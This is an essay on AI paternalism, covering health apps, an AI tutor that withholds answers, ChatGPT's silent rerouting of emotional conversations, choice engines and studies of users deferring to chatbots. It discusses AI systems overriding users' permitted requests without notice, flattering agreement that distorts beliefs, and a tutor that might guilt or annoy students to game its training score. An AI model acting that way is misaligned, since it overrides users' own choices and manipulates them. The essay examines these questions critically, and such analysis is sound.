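When a program chooses how to influence someone, it may be unclear who is interfering. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, argues that the app itself can be the paternalist. He derives four requirements from Gerald Dworkin's definition: the paternalist must act intentionally, have some notion of the person's good, interfere with the person's liberty or autonomy, and do so without consent.

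An app has no intentions and no notion of the good, so Kühler relaxes the first two requirements. He accepts goal-directed behavior in place of intention, and a preset pattern in health data in place of a notion of the good. As an example of interference, he imagines an app that detects a food intolerance the user doesn't know about from their data, then leaves certain ingredients out of its recipes and shopping lists. The user agreed to use the app but can't have agreed to omissions they know nothing about. Kühler compares the app to a friend you have allowed to influence your decisions, but who hides good options from you because they think you wouldn't benefit from them.

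A reviewer of Kühler's paper objected that if a health insurer makes patients use an app, the insurer is the paternalist. Kühler replies that the app can be one too. He compares it to an older child whose parents tell them to look after a younger one. The older child also becomes a paternalist, even if the parents remain one.

The comparison assumes too much, because the older child has opinions about what the younger one should do. Google's PEARL program had no opinion of how well people ran their lives. It sent some of them a message at 6 a.m. because it predicted from its data that they would then walk more. On Quong's account, if anyone acted paternalistically, it was the people who built the program. Kühler is right that perhaps no employee chose a particular omission or could explain it. But somebody chose the target and released the program, and blaming the app could distract from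 the only people who can change it.

Kühler also argues that apps can't be means or ends paternalists, because they can't distinguish between health as a means and health as an end. That is true of a program designed only to raise a step count. But a coach built on a current language model can ask Tom what he wants his health for, and its developer can instruct it to work toward that goal.

### When the motive is money

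A company that earns more when Tom's blood pressure falls, as it might under Medicare's ACCESS program, may not be acting for his good. If it keeps reminding him mainly for the money, it isn't being paternalistic by Gerald Dworkin's definition, because his third condition requires that it act only because it believes this will benefit Tom. That is hardly a defense, since people sometimes forgive meddling because it is kind, and meddling for money doesn't have that excuse. Shiffrin's doubts about the third condition seem justified here, because the company substitutes its judgment for Tom's whatever its motive.

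A company's motive is easiest to see when what earns the payment differs from what the patient's health requires. A fall in systolic blood pressure from 150 to 141 narrowly misses CMS's example of an ACCESS target, while a fall from 180 to 165 meets it but leaves the patient's blood pressure dangerously high. If the coach keeps pressing the patient at 141 but stops pressing the one at 165, the company is pursuing the payment rather than the patients' health.

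### The dispute over ChatGPT's routing

In 2025, OpenAI began moving emotional conversations in ChatGPT to a different model, and many users objected to this as paternalistic. Some of them were already angry that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, a model many people found warm, with GPT-5 on August 7. OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analyzed 1,482 posts from those days, one of which compared the company to "a tyrant parent yanking the plate away". Among posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 51.6% also made claims about rights, compared with 14.9% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Only 31 posts used such words, so the difference is suggestive at best.

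On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model "regardless of which model a person first selected". Two weeks later, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set out a principle to "treat our adult users like adults", according to *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* by Lex, a ChatGPT user. In late September, Lex found that the system was already switching models. The Decoder reports that even harmless emotional messages often triggered the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, then confirmed that the switch applied to "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). He said that it worked message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked.

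Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the switching off or easily tell when it happened. One user complained of "silent overrides". Nield compares their experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on when no children are around.

This looks more like interference than a tutor's open refusal does. Users had chosen a model from a menu, which many of them paid for, and got a reply from a different model without notice. OpenAI's announcement might count as notice for people in acute distress, but someone grumbling about work would be unlikely to think it applied to them. Users could not reliably find out which model had replied by asking ChatGPT, either. In a forum thread started by Diana (2025), *Behavior regression in GPT-4o narrative and psychological depth (Oct 2025)*, a user quotes an OpenAI help page that warns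 that a model can be wrong about which model it is. The page tells users to rely on a "Used GPT-5" label instead, but another user replied that the label appeared only when they hovered over a small icon on a computer, and not at all in the mobile app.

OpenAI had a serious reason for the switch. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that mental health clinicians compared replies to difficult messages and found 39 to 52% fewer undesired ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time. They judged the replies, which are a proxy for what happens to the people who receive them.

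OpenAI also accepts that its detection system raises false alarms. The company estimates that 0.15% of users each week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, it would correctly flag 135 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so roughly 88% of those it flagged would show no such signs. The detector could still be worthwhile, since a false alarm may lead only to a stiff reply while a missed case could end in a death, but most of the people it affected would have been misjudged.

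For someone in acute distress, the switch resembles holding a man back from a damaged bridge, because the person may not be choosing freely. A soft paternalist would then check whether they were, and return the choice if so. OpenAI's system didn't do this. The Decoder reports that when OpenAI later took questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit, users described switches triggered by venting about work and by fictional violence in Dungeons & Dragons. Some replies now carried a note that another model had produced them, so these switches were no longer hidden, but users complained that they couldn't refuse them and asked for a way to turn the system off. These users were unusually engaged, and most people who use ChatGPT never choose a model.

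*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests that the wider protests over GPT-4o were a grief reaction to losing a model people had become attached to, rather than a rational assessment of lost capabilities. If so, a soft paternalist might give the objections less weight. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment and 13% described depending on the model for work or other practical tasks. But attachment to something doesn't show that a person can't make decisions about it. A company that treats objections as symptoms of grief will find it hard to learn that it has made a mistake.

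Other users doubted that OpenAI was acting for their good. Fortune (2025) had reported in August that GPT-5 used a router to choose between cheaper and more expensive models, and some people in Diana's thread concluded that safety was an excuse to save money. Another user pointed out that people can't infer OpenAI's costs from its prices. The company may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits. Users had the same complaint about losing their choice of model, whichever motive was strongest.

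That complaint continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 27,560 that made a specific demand, about 21% opposed changes to a model's behavior, including routing, and 20% called for more control over which model users get. These figures are rough because an AI model sorted the posts, and Wu has not yet checked how it classified demands against human judgments. They also describe people who joined a protest, not ChatGPT users in general.

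*Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) argues that developers tend to treat such cases as a choice between safety and autonomy and say little about the options in between. If a user is venting about work, ChatGPT could keep the model they chose and offer the more careful one. In an emergency, it could switch without asking, tell the user at once, and let them switch back after a check.

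## Whether overriding a user's judgment can be justified

Some paternalism is widely accepted. Most countries require drivers to wear seat belts, even drivers who know the risks and find the belt uncomfortable. So a developer whose app keeps pressing a user to take his pills to prevent a stroke may be acting paternalistically and still be doing the right thing, provided that avoiding a stroke is good for him. But people object to paternalism for several reasons, and evidence that answers one objection may not answer the others.

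### Who knows best

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may not force adults to do something merely because it would be good for them. One of his reasons, which Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* quotes, was that each person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing those that can be possessed by anyone else" about his own life. Outsiders have to rely on general presumptions, which may be wrong, or right in general but wrong for a particular person.

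Mill was thinking of neighbors and officials, who have to presume more about Tom than a company that has his daily readings, pharmacy records and grocery orders. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who wrote *Nudge* with the economist Richard Thaler, thinks that AI can therefore improve people's choices without removing any options. His paper *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) describes "choice engines", which make up for consumers' missing information and biases and are meant to reduce internalities, the costs that people impose on their future selves. Someone imposes such a cost by buying a refrigerator because it is cheap and then paying for its heavy use of electricity for fifteen years. A choice engine could estimate the running costs for that household and list a better model first, while leaving every other model on sale.

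Sunstein adds in *Brave New World?* (2025) that the engines could take account of harm to other people, and might even require consumers to do so. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that such engines, which the law could authorize or require, would serve the values that led Mill and the economist Friedrich Hayek to defend free choice. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) describes nudges as an earlier attempt to improve people's choices without restricting their freedom, and warns that AI makes it more tempting to let technology rule us.

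One of Sunstein's own examples shows that Mill's argument still has some force. Many American utilities send home energy reports, which compare a household's energy use with its neighbors'. In a draft of *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) notes that some people would pay not to receive the reports, which seem to make these people worse off. Suppose that of 100 households, 70 would each pay $5 for the reports and 30 would each pay $9 to avoid them. Sending them to everyone is worth 70 × 5 − 30 × 9 = $80, while sending them only to people who want them is worth $350. But if all 100 households use less electricity after a report, a company whose outcome target is energy saved has no reason to leave anyone out.

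Sunstein proposes better targeting. That may work, but the simplest way to find the 30 households is to ask, because households know how much the reports annoy them. Similarly, a developer with good data can estimate Tom's risk of a stroke better than Tom can, but Tom still knows best how much he enjoys his dinners. AI has weakened Mill's argument much more on facts such as risk than on how much those facts matter to a person.

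Sunstein also accepts that the engines may be biased, perhaps in ways nobody can anticipate, and that self-interested companies could use them to exploit people's mistakes. A developer who knows more than Tom can therefore still give him worse advice than he would give himself. Sunstein wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation.

### A guide that is usually right

Mill also argued that judgment, like a muscle, improves only with use, so people who let custom decide for them get no practice at working out what is best. This argument doesn't depend on who knows more. *Brave New Nudge* uses it against Sunstein, who himself remarks that "the words of On Liberty are epistemic, but the music is romantic". In the essay's example, a woman accepts a choice engine's advice and gets a better car than she would have picked. Doing this once does her no harm. But if she does it with every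 important decision for ten years, she may no longer be able to tell when she should reject the advice, even though she is still free to. Better advice is more reasonable to follow, so it leaves her with less practice.

A hypothetical example shows when this would matter most. Suppose practiced users reject half of the recommendations that are bad for them and 5% of the good ones, while users who are out of practice reject 10% of the bad ones and none of the good ones. Suppose also that users who reject a bad recommendation always make a good choice instead, and those who reject a good one always make a bad choice.

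| Good recommendations in every 100 | Good choices by practiced users | Good choices by users out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 86 | 82 |
| 40 | 68 | 46 |

With the better engine, users make 4 fewer good choices in 100 than they would if they had practice. If the engine's owner begins to favor products that pay a commission, and only 40 recommendations in 100 are still good, they make 22 fewer. The freedom to ignore an engine protects people from such a change only if they notice that the advice has got worse.

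*Brave New Nudge* cites evidence that AI is already weakening people's judgment, but none of it comes from choice engines. One example is the Turkish mathematics trial, in which ordinary GPT-4 lowered exam scores but the version that gave hints did not. Another is a 2025 experiment by Becker and colleagues, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, although they had expected to be 24% faster. The programmers misjudged how much the tools helped, which is different from losing the ability to work without them.

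Losing a skill doesn't always make people less independent. *Who's in Charge?*, a paper led by researchers at Anthropic, gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. It counts a lost skill as disempowering only if people needed it to see their situation accurately, to sense what matters to them, or to act accordingly. Comparing refrigerators probably isn't such a skill, but deciding how much risk to accept for a pleasure probably is. Tom practices this whenever he weighs his dinners against his health.

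Some opponents of nudging would therefore want developers to strengthen people's judgment instead of steering it. Sunstein, in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, says they prefer "boosts", such as teaching people statistics or how to choose food at a restaurant. An app could boost Tom's judgment by teaching him to compare an 18% risk of a stroke with a 14% risk, and then leave the decision to him. Sunstein adds that many people find it hard to distinguish boosts from informative nudges, such as warnings.

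Mill's point about practice supports the tutor that refuses to give Maya the answer. If her algebra improves only with practice, making her work out the last steps herself gives her the practice she needs, though she loses a little practice at deciding how to study. Someone who values people's judgment because it can grow therefore has a reason to override some of their requests, especially requests to avoid the work that would make it grow.

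### Whose goals the system serves

Sunstein and Thaler think nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". This appears to rule out ends paternalism, since a nudge that passes the test serves a goal the person holds. The difficulty is that people judge differently at different times.

Suppose Maya gives 10 points of value to the relief of having the finished answer and 12 to the marks she will lose by copying it. Like many people, she gives less weight to anything in the future, in her case 0.7 of its full value. At eleven at night, the relief is immediate and counts for 10, while the marks are in the future and count for 0.7 × 12 = 8.4, so she asks the tutor for the answer. At noon that day, both were in the future. The relief counted for 0.7 × 10 = 7 and the marks for 8.4, so she would have wanted the tutor to refuse. Economists call this pattern present bias.

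If Maya told the tutor at noon to refuse, it can follow her instruction, and there's a good chance she'll be glad it did. But the numbers don't show that her noon judgment is right. She might have planned too strictly because she wasn't tired yet. A developer who assumes that the earlier judgment is always the real one has added a view about how to live that may be sensible but isn't hers.

Tom shows no such reversal. Suppose he values a dinner at 10 and the harm it does to his health at 6. He prefers the dinner whether someone asks him at the table (10 against 4.2) or a week before (7 against 4.2). So a choice engine would have no evidence for treating his dinners as a lapse of self-control. Sunstein reports the same objection from antipaternalists, who suggest that people who eat brownies may just really like them.

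Sunstein's engines would steer people toward what they would choose with adequate information and no behavioral biases. *Brave New Nudge* objects that the engine must then decide what counts as a bias, though in practice its designers make that decision. If they classify a taste for rich food as a bias, the engine will always treat salad as the user's "unbiased" choice. *The Paternalistic Turn in Behavioral Law and Economics* identifies "true preferences" as the fundamental standard of behavioral policy, but that standard is useful only if someone can find out what those preferences are.

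A further problem with learning people's goals from their behavior is that the system influences that behavior. After a year, Tom's shopping partly reflects the system's own recommendations. Cosmos Institute's *The Model and the Tree* adds that behavior shows who people have been rather than who they are trying to be. A service that notices someone watching a cooking show might offer more reality television, when the person would have preferred guides to dishes they had always wanted to make. The service could find this out by asking. People don't always describe their goals well, but a goal that Maya stated herself is better evidence of what she wants than a prediction based on students who resemble her.

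Under the argument from ends, a system may override a request if there is evidence that doing so serves a goal the person actually holds. Such evidence sometimes exists, and a tutor that refuses Maya's request may have it. An app that presses Tom to give up his dinners would need to show that he values something else more, such as sailing with his granddaughter.

### Respect for a competent adult

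Suppose you write an angry late-night message to your sister, and a friend deletes it before you can send it. The friend may be right that you would have regretted sending it, but you could still object that the decision was yours. According to the argument from respect, competent adults are entitled to run their own lives, so taking a decision away from them wrongs them even if they end up better off. More evidence that they benefit can't answer this argument, because it doesn't depend on whether they do.

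The American philosopher Sarah Conly rejects the objection from paternalism. As Sunstein describes her position, paternalism is acceptable, and may even be required, if its benefits outweigh its costs, and freedom of choice doesn't automatically defeat the case for it. In her book *Against Autonomy* (2013), she argues that everyone, including the people who make the rules, is prone to errors of reasoning, so protecting people from those errors doesn't treat them as inferior.

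This is a good reply to the complaint that paternalism is insulting. It is a weaker reply to the complaint that the decision belonged to someone else, since your friend doesn't gain control of your messages by being as likely as you are to send angry ones. Conly's proposal would also give little support to a developer who wants to override Tom, because she defends coercion as a way to help people achieve their own long-term goals, and Tom has weighed his goals and chosen the dinners.

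Whether overriding a user's judgment can be justified depends largely on whether respect is an absolute limit or one weighty consideration among others. If it is absolute, seat belt laws are wrong insofar as they exist to protect the driver, and few people believe that. If it can be outweighed, the developer has to compare what the interference achieves with how much of the person's life it takes over. Putting on a seat belt takes a second and makes the driver somewhat less comfortable. Tom's treatment would take away ten years of dinners he enjoys, and it would prevent a stroke in about four of every hundred people like him. Seat belt laws are therefore no precedent for disregarding Tom's refusal.

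The comparison could still justify asking Tom one more question. If he tells the app to stop mentioning the pills, it could ask whether he would like to hear about them again in six months. The question would take a few seconds of his time and leave him in control. Hiding recipes from him would be much harder to justify, because he would lose part of the decision without knowing it.

### Whether the argument from legitimacy covers companies

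A government that wants to improve its citizens' lives has to decide what counts as an improvement, and citizens disagree. In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), the philosophers Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius proposed an answer they call pragmatic subjectivism. They argue that even if some theory of well-being is objectively correct, respect for persons forbids policymakers to assume it. In their view, policymakers should promote what the people they serve see as good for themselves, which means pleasure for hedonists and excellence for followers of Aristotle.

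Haybron and Tiberius distinguish people's values from their passing preferences, and argue that policy should serve the values. An institution could refuse a request that conflicted with those values, so this is not a proposal to maximize reported satisfaction. A tutor could withhold the answer Maya asks for because she cares about passing. But an app could not treat low blood pressure as Tom's overriding good just because philosophers or doctors had established it as such. It would have to help him pursue both his dinners and his time with his granddaughter, and accept how he balances them.

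The argument applies directly to Medicare's ACCESS program, because a public agency chose the targets. Patients choose whether to join, and most presumably want their blood pressure under control. But someone like Tom has a different idea of what is good for him, and the payment formula does not account for it.

The argument applies less obviously to private companies. A state can fine and imprison people, and few citizens can easily leave, whereas a company has no such powers and its customers can delete the app. We also let private organizations promote particular views of the good life. A monastery may teach obedience and a boxing gym toughness, and we don't expect either to serve people who want something else. By that comparison, a startup that sells a strict health coach to people who want one does not need to justify its authority as a state does.

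A general-purpose assistant is harder to compare with a gym. *Who's in Charge?* cites more than 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone in late 2025. These users include hedonists, monks and people like Tom, and most of them came for help with a task, not for a way of life. They can't vote out the managers who choose the assistant's targets. They can leave, but a rival may have much the same targets, and some people have to use whichever assistant their school or employer has bought.

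*The Model and the Tree* argues that people may be able to avoid each nudge but not a whole environment of personalized ones. Someone who meets 50 nudges in a day, and has a 95% chance of noticing and resisting each one, has about an 8% chance (0.95⁵⁰) of resisting them all. Giving in to one nudge hardly matters if the next pushes the other way, but when a single company applies one target to hundreds of millions of people, its nudges mostly push in the same direction. Small effects on each person can then change what a whole society eats or believes.

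The legitimacy argument therefore applies to companies to varying degrees. It is strongest when a company's users are many and diverse, can't easily leave, and didn't come for the outcome the company is pursuing. A large company could answer much of it by offering several targets and letting people choose. Not being a government doesn't exempt a company, because Haybron and Tiberius appeal to respect for persons, which companies also owe.

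### Making people able, or making them do it

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an approach that seems to avoid the conflict. They distinguish capabilities, what people are really able to do and be, from functionings, what they actually do and are. Someone who fasts and someone who starves are both undernourished, but only the one fasting could have eaten. The approach implies that a government should usually make sure people can be well nourished and let them decide whether to eat.

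For Tom, a capability target would measure whether he can afford his pills, understands what they do, can easily get a refill and knows how to cook a low-salt dinner he might like. An app could score perfectly on all of these while his blood pressure stayed at 150. That would respect his choice, but the organizations in ACCESS would earn nothing for it. Capability targets fit learning better, because an unaided test measures what Maya can do, and she can ignore algebra after she passes. A tutor aimed at learning can therefore increase a person's options even when it refuses a request, whereas a coach aimed at blood pressure succeeds only if the patient lives in a certain way.

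The philosopher Rutger Claassen doubts that governments following the capability approach can leave functionings to individual choice. In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), he examines the exceptions Nussbaum allows and identifies five kinds of case in which a government would have to promote functionings. The familiar case is children, because a child who has the opportunity to learn to read but doesn't take it becomes an adult with fewer capabilities. Claassen warns that some of the exceptions may expand until promoting functionings is no longer exceptional.

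For example, a stroke would take away Tom's ability to sail, drive and perhaps speak, so anyone who wants him to keep his capabilities has a reason to want him to be healthy, not just able to be healthy. The same reasoning applies to smoking, skiing and staying up late, all of which put some later ability at risk. Claassen thinks that how far this reasoning extends depends on how many capabilities are on the list, how high a minimum level people are supposed to reach, and how much responsibility they bear for falling below it. A developer who adopts "empowerment" as a goal will face the same questions and can't answer them by measuring more carefully.

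### The reply that no target is neutral

Defenders of outcome targets reply to all these arguments that users are being influenced anyway. "No website lacks a design", as Sunstein writes, and every design makes some choices more likely than others. A developer who rejects outcome targets to protect autonomy and trains on thumbs-up ratings instead has still chosen a target. In Cheng's experiments, flattering chatbots left people less willing to apologize, an effect none of them had asked for. If every target shapes people, defenders argue, developers should choose one that does them good.

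That reply succeeds against anyone who thinks satisfaction or engagement is a harmless default. *Who's in Charge?* adds some evidence from more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users rated. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgments or important personal decisions. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of these. A developer who trained directly on such ratings might reward the AI for taking over people's judgment.

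The effect of a real reward model was less clear. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, and kept the 360 most likely to draw them. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each prompt 32 times, and selected the replies scored highest by a standard reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting more strongly for a high score did not much change how often the replies were disempowering. So an existing target isn't necessarily neutral, because it can leave a tendency the model already had roughly unchanged.

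The reply gives less support to overriding people's choices. A developer has to put some meal at the top of a list, but could easily not send Tom a thirtieth reminder. Because some influence is inevitable, the developer has a reason to choose good defaults. Continuing to push after a user has rejected the default is an additional act that needs its own justification. Similarly, although every car comes with seat belts, a law that makes people fasten them has to be defended separately.

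### Users who ask to be told what to do

Some people want an AI system to override their judgment, or at least to replace it. Sunstein points out that people also choose whether to choose, and many would rather not compare forty pension funds, for example. He argues that accepting someone's preference to leave a decision to others isn't paternalistic, whereas forcing them to decide might be.

*Who's in Charge?* examines how far people hand over their judgment to AI. It used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, without the researchers reading users' messages themselves. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. But people handed over the most judgment on subjects where the answer depended on their own values. Moderate or severe cases of any kind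 made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health, compared with under 1% in software development.

Most of these users sought Claude's direction without being pushed. They had nearly always asked for the verdicts Claude gave on right and wrong, and they seldom disagreed. Others asked Claude to write messages to a partner, sent them word for word and came back for the next one. A few addressed Claude as "Master" and asked permission for routine decisions. One group of heavily dependent users asked questions such as whether to shower or eat first.

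These users consented, so answering them isn't paternalistic by Gerald Dworkin's definition, but it is less clear how much their consent counts. Consent to surgery counts because the patient knows roughly what surgeons do, has heard the risks and can refuse. People who ask a chatbot whether to leave a partner may not know that it has only their side of the story, or that it tends to agree with whoever is asking. The study found that flattering agreement, not invented facts, was the most common source of potentially distorted beliefs, and a user who expects impartial advice has not consented to that.

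The user's condition also matters. Users who showed signs of crisis, strong attachment or dependence were more likely to hand over their judgment. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. A person who says "I can't think for myself" may just be exhausted that week, and a developer who treats this as a lasting instruction would be misreading it. But Sunstein's point still holds for these users. Someone overwhelmed by decisions may be much better off if something else makes the small ones.

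Users' later regret is a partial check on whether their consent was sound. In about 270 of the sampled conversations (0.018%), the researchers found signs that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Many regretted sending messages Claude had drafted, with comments such as "it wasn't me". In the separate set of rated conversations, users gave a thumbs up much less often than average to those with such signs. Users who had adopted false beliefs mostly showed no regret, and they rated their conversations above average. So regret can show that someone's consent was mistaken, but a lack of regret shows little, especially since people who regret following advice may never return to the chat to say so.

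These figures are limited because the researchers could see only single conversations, not what happened afterwards, and had to infer people's values from what they typed. The automated severity labels were usually within one level of the human ones, which is good enough for broad patterns but not for exact rates. The study also can't show how people would have decided without Claude, and some might have sent a worse message on their own.

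Refusing to tell people what to do can also be paternalistic, so it would be a mistake to conclude that an AI system should refuse. In the test with artificial prompts, a reply could avoid counting as disempowering by declining to answer, sending the user back to their own values or asking for consent. Someone who has thought about an email for an hour might ask whether to send it and get a question about what matters most to them. If the developer trained the system to reply that way because deciding alone is good for people, the developer has, for the user's own good, overridden a clear request. The developer has then made independence the outcome target, and every argument against pressing health on Tom applies to that target too.

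The researchers partly anticipate this. They write that deference is not disempowering in itself, nor necessarily a problem, and that users' high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. They also hold that people must discover their values for themselves, an attractive ideal that not everybody shares. A nun who has taken a vow of obedience, for example, has given up many decisions for the sake of her values.

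Consent is worth more when people know what they are handing over and can take it back. Mill thought that nobody could validly sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would end the freedom that made their choices worth respecting. A user who asks a chatbot to decide what to say in an email keeps that freedom, since they can ignore the answer or decide the next email alone. Users who ask for a decision on everything, and no longer believe they can manage without one, are closer to giving up their later choices too. An AI system can answer their question and also tell them what information about their situation it lacks, which helps them decide whether to follow the advice.

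## What the developer takes on, and how users can share the choice of goal

A developer who trains a chatbot on approval leaves most decisions about what is good for people to the people themselves. A developer who targets an outcome, such as health or learning, has to choose that outcome, decide how much of other goods to give up for it, and follow people long enough to see whether they benefit. The developer also has to answer for failures and to the people who gain least. Users can make some of the choices themselves, but the developer still has to do most of the measuring and remains mostly accountable for the results.

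### The developer's responsibilities

Tom's coach could aim to lower his blood pressure, lengthen his life, keep him able to sail, or help him enjoy his dinners at the least risk. His medical data doesn't determine which goal to choose. A developer who promises only to respect users' choices has also chosen a value. A commentary in Lawfare objects that Anthropic made such a choice when it built Claude's constitution around privacy, self-determination and individual well-being, which the commentary calls the values of Western, educated and rich societies. An app that consults only Tom may seem rude to a family that makes medical decisions together.

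The developer also decides how much of one good to give up for another. Suppose the coach persuades a hundred people like Tom to change their diet and take their pills for ten years. On the invented risks used earlier, about four of them avoid a stroke, and the hundred eat 365,000 dinners that they enjoy less, or roughly 90,000 for each stroke avoided. The exchange may well be worth it, since a stroke can take away a person's speech and the new dinners may be only slightly worse. But a developer who presses all hundred has judged that it is, even if nobody at the company has calculated the ratio.

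A developer has a harder time denying responsibility for a failure when its system has refused a request. If a chatbot gives Maya the answer she asked for and she fails her exam, she shares the blame, but if a tutor refuses and she fails, the developer can't reply that it did as she wished. Suppose that, out of every 100 students, refusing causes 12 to pass who would have failed and 4 to give up and fail who would have passed. A randomized trial would show only the net gain of 8, the same result as if refusing had helped 8 students and harmed none. The developer therefore can't identify the 4 students it harmed, and may not know that it harmed any.

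Averages also hide unequal gains. In Sierra Leone, Gemini helped the strongest students most. Anderson and colleagues want developers to check which groups of users get agreement, disagreement or refusal. An AI tutor might withhold answers more often from students who write poor English because they seem to need the practice. Those students would get less of the help they asked for, and the average score might still rise.

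### The privacy cost of finding out

Anderson and colleagues would let users accept or decline follow-up questions used to measure whether advice helped. Developers would use the answers first to evaluate their systems and later, if the measures prove valid, to train them. Some questions could come from established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people to judge their lives as a whole.

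They also want the system to notice when someone keeps seeking reassurance, grows more distressed, loses sleep or depends on it for ordinary decisions. The company needs to keep and analyze three weeks of Maya's conversations to notice that she has slept badly all that time. An insurer, an employer or an ex-husband's lawyer might want to see that record.

Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement is difficult and may encourage surveillance. They reply that developers should collect as little as possible, with consent, and that companies already optimize for engagement and retention without anyone auditing how this affects people's lives. The second point is a good reason to measure outcomes, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of measurement intrude equally on privacy. A count of Maya's visits reveals much less about her than her answer when asked whether she regrets leaving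 her boyfriend.

Asking for consent also makes the data less accurate. Suppose 1,000 people follow a chatbot's advice and 300 come to regret it. If 10% of those 300 and 30% of the other 700 answer the follow-up, the developer hears from 30 people with regrets and 210 without. It would estimate that 12.5% of people regret the advice, when the true figure is 30%. Paying people to answer or asking a small sample several times might narrow the gap.

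Testing needs only a small sample. A thousand answers from a representative group would be enough to estimate the rate of regret to within about three percentage points. Training usually needs far more; Meta's team used a million examples to train a model to predict heart reactions. A developer who measures the outcome in tests before release, but doesn't use it in the reward, can therefore learn a good deal from a few thousand volunteers without tracking other users.

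### A mode that users choose

Anderson and colleagues propose a well-being mode for personal advice, coaching and self-improvement, but not for work such as coding. Users would begin by choosing a role for the assistant. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. The concierge would finish Maya's practice problem, the collaborator would work on it with her, and the coach would ask her to try the last steps.

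Anderson and colleagues think that today's assistants mostly act as concierges, with few options between complying and refusing. In the mode they propose, an assistant that disagrees would briefly explain why, without moralizing, by referring to the user's own goals and the evidence. It could begin with a nudge, move to a direct challenge, and suggest outside help when the stakes are higher. The user could override it, change the goal or switch roles at any point. The company would have to disclose what each mode optimizes for and repeat its tests after major updates.

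They respond to the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, can leave it and can see the reasons behind it. They concede that defaults, labels and screen layout can still steer people, and want someone to audit these as well. For example, a company that named its modes "Grow" and "Just tell me" would be influencing which one users choose.

Letting users choose the goal answers the paternalism objection partly because the goal then applies to fewer people. In Ibrahim's experiment, more than half of the people who tried three chatbots chose to keep the flattering one. Anderson and colleagues propose a new mode in response to flattery but would leave the ordinary default in place, so people who never open the settings would still be flattered. Nobody has yet tested whether people who switch to the new mode would be better off.

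A right to override also creates a problem in training. Suppose Maya's expected score on a later test is 0.65 if she keeps working from hints and 0.50 if she overrides the tutor and takes the answer. Training on these scores would favor any message that talks her out of overriding, whether it gives her a good reason or makes her feel guilty. If the developer left overridden conversations out of the data, the tutor could raise its average by annoying weak students until they overrode it, much as surgeons improved their published death rates by turning away very sick patients. After an override, the developer could instead credit the tutor with the score expected just before it. The tutor would then gain nothing by preventing or provoking an override, as long as the estimate was accurate.

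A company might prefer to skip the new training and give an existing model different instructions. Anderson and colleagues argue that a model trained for approval would keep working against such instructions. The Turkish trial suggests that instructions can still achieve a lot, since GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base only in its prompt.

### Maya at noon and at eleven

Suppose Maya turns on her AI tutor's study mode at noon and asks it for the finished answer at eleven that night. Under the proposal she can override the tutor, but her earlier choice gave it permission to hold back the answer until she objected and to remind her why she had wanted that.

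Some people want a stronger commitment. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before they pass the Sirens, and orders them to ignore him when he begs for release. He knew what he would ask for and why, and the danger would end once the ship had passed. Switching on a study mode is usually a much vaguer commitment. Maya may have expected a few hints rather than a refusal on the night before an exam, and she couldn't have known at noon that her teacher would drop the topic at six.

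A delay might serve her better than a lock. In the earlier example, the marks she would lose by copying were worth 12 points to her at noon but only 8.4 at night. At noon she wants the tutor to refuse whenever the relief of having the answer is worth less than 12. At eleven that night she asks for it whenever the relief is worth more than 8.4. If getting the answer meant a wait that bothered her as much as losing 3.6 points, she would ask only when the relief was worth more than 12, as she had wanted at noon. A lock would also stop her when the relief was worth 15, which she would have agreed at noon was a good reason to get the answer.

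Nobody can measure these points, and ten minutes is a long wait for someone who has to catch a bus, so Maya should set the delay herself. If she wants a lock, the developer should make her ask for it specifically and set a time when it ends. She can easily get around either arrangement, because another chatbot will give her the answer.

### Who should have the authority to set goals

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen and colleagues focus mainly on who decides. They distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorize a system to help them act in line with their own higher goals, from technocratic imposition, in which someone else defines or enforces those goals. People could also choose a system that only follows instructions. Laukkonen and colleagues want many legitimate centers of oversight instead of a single institution, and discuss public constitutions, audits and ways to settle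 disputes.

They also point out that people can justify avoiding harm whatever their values. Hedonists, monks and Tom can all agree that a chatbot shouldn't help someone build a bomb, but they disagree about what makes a life flourish. A company therefore needs better authority to pursue an outcome than to enforce a safety rule.

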